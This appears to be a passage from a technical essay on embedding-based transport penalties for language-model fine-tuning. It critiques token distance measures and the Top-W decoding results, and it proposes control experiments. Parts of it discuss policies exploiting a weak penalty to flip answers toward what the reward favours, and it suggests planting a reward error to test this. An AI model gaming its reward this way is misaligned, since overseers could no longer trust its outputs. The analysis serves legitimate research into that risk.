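Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis that the space around each token is smooth and roughly flat, and often rejected it in several open models. This is a reason not to assume that a given distance means the same thing everywhere in the vocabulary, though it doesn't show that distances are wrong.

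### Dominant directions and arbitrary scales

A few directions can dominate embedding distances. If 100 coordinates each have a variance of 1 across the vocabulary and another has a variance of 100, that last coordinate accounts for half of the average squared distance. If it encodes something like word frequency, half of the measured "difference in meaning" is a difference in how common the words are. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes checking a model's geometry to determine whether cosine similarity is reliable for that model.

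Frequency also distorts cosine similarity between contextual vectors, which represent a word as used in a particular sentence. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared pairs of uses of a word in the same sense and found that their similarity was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency. For a word a thousand times as common, similarity would be about 0.1 lower, even though both uses have the same meaning.

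Steck and colleagues (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection. Some training objectives determine only the dot products between vectors, and many sets of embeddings have the same dot products. The same freedom exists for a language model's output embeddings. Let "cat" be at (2, 2), "kitten" at (2, 1) and "table" at (1, 2). If one triples the first coordinate of every embedding and divides the first coordinate of every hidden state by three, all scores and probabilities stay the same. One can do this to the second coordinate instead:

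| Version of the same model | Cat to kitten: distance (cosine) | Cat to table: distance (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 (0.95) | 1 (0.95) |
| First coordinate tripled | 1 (0.99) | 3 (0.96) |
| Second coordinate tripled | 3 (0.96) | 1 (0.99) |

The model's predictions do not determine which version is right, although regularisation and the course of training will favour some over others. Models that use one table for both input and output have less of this freedom, because rescaling the table also changes the model's input vectors.

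*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from a mismatch between training and measurement. If training fixes every vector's length at 1, the freedom disappears, and cosine and Euclidean distance rank all pairs identically. The paper accepts that caution is right for models trained on plain dot products. Language models usually score tokens with plain dot products, so the caution applies to the embeddings that a token penalty would use.

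Dividing each embedding coordinate by its standard deviation across the vocabulary makes distances independent of how each coordinate is scaled. It also stops a single coordinate from dominating the distance. But it gives every coordinate equal weight, including those that contain mostly noise, and it can't separate words with opposite meanings.

### What a perfect token cost would still miss

Even if all these faults were fixed and people agreed on the distance between every pair of tokens, the penalty would still compare next tokens after the same prefix, and some differences in meaning depend on later words.

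If a reference completes "The food was" with "good" 90% of the time and "not bad" 10% of the time, and the policy reverses these shares, the meaning barely changes, so the distance between "good" and "not" should be about zero. If the remaining 10% is instead "not good", the same reversal changes the meaning completely, but at the first token, probability still moves from "good" to "not". The next token adds nothing to the divergence in either case, because the policy and the reference give the same probabilities after "not". The distance between "good" and "not" is the same in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

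Letting the cost depend on the prefix wouldn't help, since the prefix is the same too. The cost would have to depend on what each model is going to write.

The same difficulty arises with reordered text, such as "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats", and with paraphrases of different length. If the policy replaces "died" with "passed away", the penalty compares "died" with "passed" alone, which could also begin "passed the exam".

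### Other sources of similarity

The trainer could instead take the costs from contextual vectors, by appending each candidate token to the prefix, running the model and comparing the resulting hidden states. This could separate the two senses of "right". WPR keeps up to 257 real tokens at each position, so the model would process about 257 times as many tokens as the response contains, or ten times as many if the trainer used only the ten most likely candidates. The results of Diera and Scherp suggest that plain distances between hidden states might still not separate opposites, so the main fault could remain despite the extra computation.

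Costs can also come from human judgements. Counter-fitting, a 2016 method, moves ready-made word vectors so that listed synonyms come closer together and listed antonyms move apart, but it corrects only the words on its lists. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, instead trained a classifier to distinguish synonyms, antonyms and words of the same category, after finding that a stricter similarity threshold often failed to keep opposites apart. They trained it on 843,000 labelled Turkish pairs, which they produced with a language model and checked against dictionaries. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 90%, the average over the three relations of a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

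A similar classifier could set the costs for the roughly 130 million neighbour entries in WPR's matrix for Gemma. However, it could not sensibly label word fragments, and even a small error rate would leave many pairs of opposites with a low cost. Training would tend to shift probability from one word to its opposite in those pairs wherever the reward favoured it.

An entailment model compares whole statements, so it can identify "not bad" as a paraphrase of "good". It doesn't work on half a sentence, so it can't supply token costs directly unless the trainer first completes each candidate. Comparing ten completed candidates in both directions takes 90 checks at every position, or about 23,000 for a response of 256 tokens. Grouping finished responses by entailment avoids this, but brings back the problem that long answers never quite entail each other.

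Embeddings of whole responses avoid the same-prefix limit with less computation, but they can misjudge negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines systems that accept a rewritten decision if its embedding is close enough to the original's. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful rewrite may replace nearly every word. In the paper's data, token overlap with the original (tokens in both texts as a share of those in either) was about 72% for a natural reversal and about 6% for a full rewrite. An embedding that responds partly to shared words will therefore place the reversal closer to the original than the faithful rewrite.

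The paper treats this as a flaw in earlier tests that made embeddings look worse at negation than they are. That correction is fair for evaluating embeddings, but it is less reassuring for a penalty, because a policy can also reverse its answer by adding "not", and the trainer can't balance the word overlap in what the policy writes.

I would expect the most practical repair to be a combination.

 

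A trainer could combine a weak KL penalty with a similarity-based term on whole responses and a separate check for contradictions. The KL penalty would still discourage strange tokens and reversals of answers to which the reference policy gives high probability. The trainer would then have two or three strengths to tune and a second model to protect from exploitation.

### Top-W decoding as a separate test

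Token distances have also had a trial outside training. Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models*, presented a decoding method called Top-W at ICML 2026. Decoding methods often discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one. Top-W looks for the set S of tokens to keep that minimises

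W(p, q_S) + a · H(q_S) − b · log Γ

where p is the model's distribution, q_S is the same distribution restricted to S and rescaled, H is entropy and Γ is the total probability of the kept tokens. The settings are a = 2.2 and b = 2.8. The Wasserstein distance W uses token embeddings with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation.

Computing W exactly at every step would take too long. Top-W instead starts from a set of likely tokens and scores each candidate i as a · log p(i) minus its distance from the nearest token in the set. It then keeps the best-scoring tokens, using a formula to decide how many, and repeats this three times.

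The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) that Llama 3.1 8B solved at different temperatures. The three rival methods use only probabilities.

| Temperature | Min-p | Top-p | Top-H | Top-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.36 | 75.62 | 77.18 | 77.26 |
| 1.0 | 48.90 | 67.93 | 76.35 | 76.72 |
| 2.0 | 13.72 | 2.65 | 39.35 | 73.09 |

Top-W had the best or joint best score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and temperature on this test, and in 12 of 15 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. In a small test of creative writing, it came first in 9 of 27 comparisons, one more than Min-p. The other methods' scores on the first two tests come from the paper that introduced Top-H.

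The large gains at high temperature probably have little to do with meaning. For the tokens already in the set, the distance is zero, and the formula for how many to keep reduces to

a · (average of log p over the kept tokens) + (b − a) · log Γ

with the average weighted by probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this is −1.43 for the first alone, −1.70 for the first two and −1.98 for all three. Distances to tokens outside the set can only lower the score of a larger choice. Top-W therefore keeps the first token alone, whatever the cost matrix contains. With two candidates, the second survives only if it is at least about 70% as likely as the first.

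Under its published formulas, Top-W often picks the most likely token, as greedy decoding always does. Temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding, so this would explain why Top-W's scores hardly fall as temperature rises. Davoodi and colleagues don't compare Top-W with greedy decoding. They use a version in which all tokens are equally far apart to show how Top-W relates to older methods, but they report no results for it. Without those results, we can't tell from the experiments whether the embeddings helped.

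### Separating meaning from leniency

The experiments of Na and colleagues leave the same question open, because WPR's lead over KL could come from a weaker penalty and not from a better measure of meaning. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training policies with four penalties:

1. Ordinary KL.
2. Transport with the true cost matrix.
3. Transport with a shuffled cost matrix.
4. Transport with the same cost for every pair of different tokens.

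The simplest shuffle, which gives every token another token's row and column, would make the penalty close to KL. The most likely next tokens at a given prefix tend to be neighbours, but after a random shuffle they almost never would be. With 512 neighbours per token in a vocabulary of 256,000, any two candidates would have about a 0.2% chance of a finite cost. The experiment would then only repeat the comparison that Na and colleagues have already made.

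A better control is to shuffle the embedding distances among the candidate tokens at each prefix, using the same shuffle whenever that prefix recurs. The penalty then uses the same distances but assigns them to the wrong pairs of tokens. The shuffle could also be restricted to tokens of similar frequency, to check that any benefit comes from meaning rather than frequency.

Each penalty needs to be tested with a range of β values so that policies can be compared at the same reward, ideally measured by people or by a stronger reward model than the one used in training. A second comparison could match the policies' KL from the reference. If the transport penalty works as intended, policies trained with it should differ from the reference more in wording and less in meaning than other policies with the same KL.

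Human raters would then read one response from the reference and one from the policy, without knowing which penalty the policy was trained with, and judge whether the two give the same answer, a different one or the opposite. They would also judge pairs of responses both drawn from the reference, as a baseline, because these differ in meaning quite often too. Distinguishing a penalty that preserves 80% of answers from one that preserves 70% takes about 290 pairs per penalty.

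| Result at equal reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True costs preserve more meaning than shuffled costs | The similarities in the cost matrix help |
| True and shuffled costs do equally well, and better than KL | Some other property of transport helps |
| All four penalties do equally well | The earlier lead came from the strength of the penalty, or from chance |

The trainer could also add a known error to the reward, such as a small bonus for "yes" on questions where the reference confidently and correctly answers "no". If opposite answers are close in embedding distance, a policy trained with a transport penalty using the true costs should learn this error sooner than one trained with KL, even if it preserves meaning better on ordinary prompts.

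A small laboratory could do all of this. Testing four penalties at eight values of β with three random seeds would require 96 training runs. At the speed Na and colleagues report, these would take about 18 days on four A100 processors, with 1,000 steps per run.
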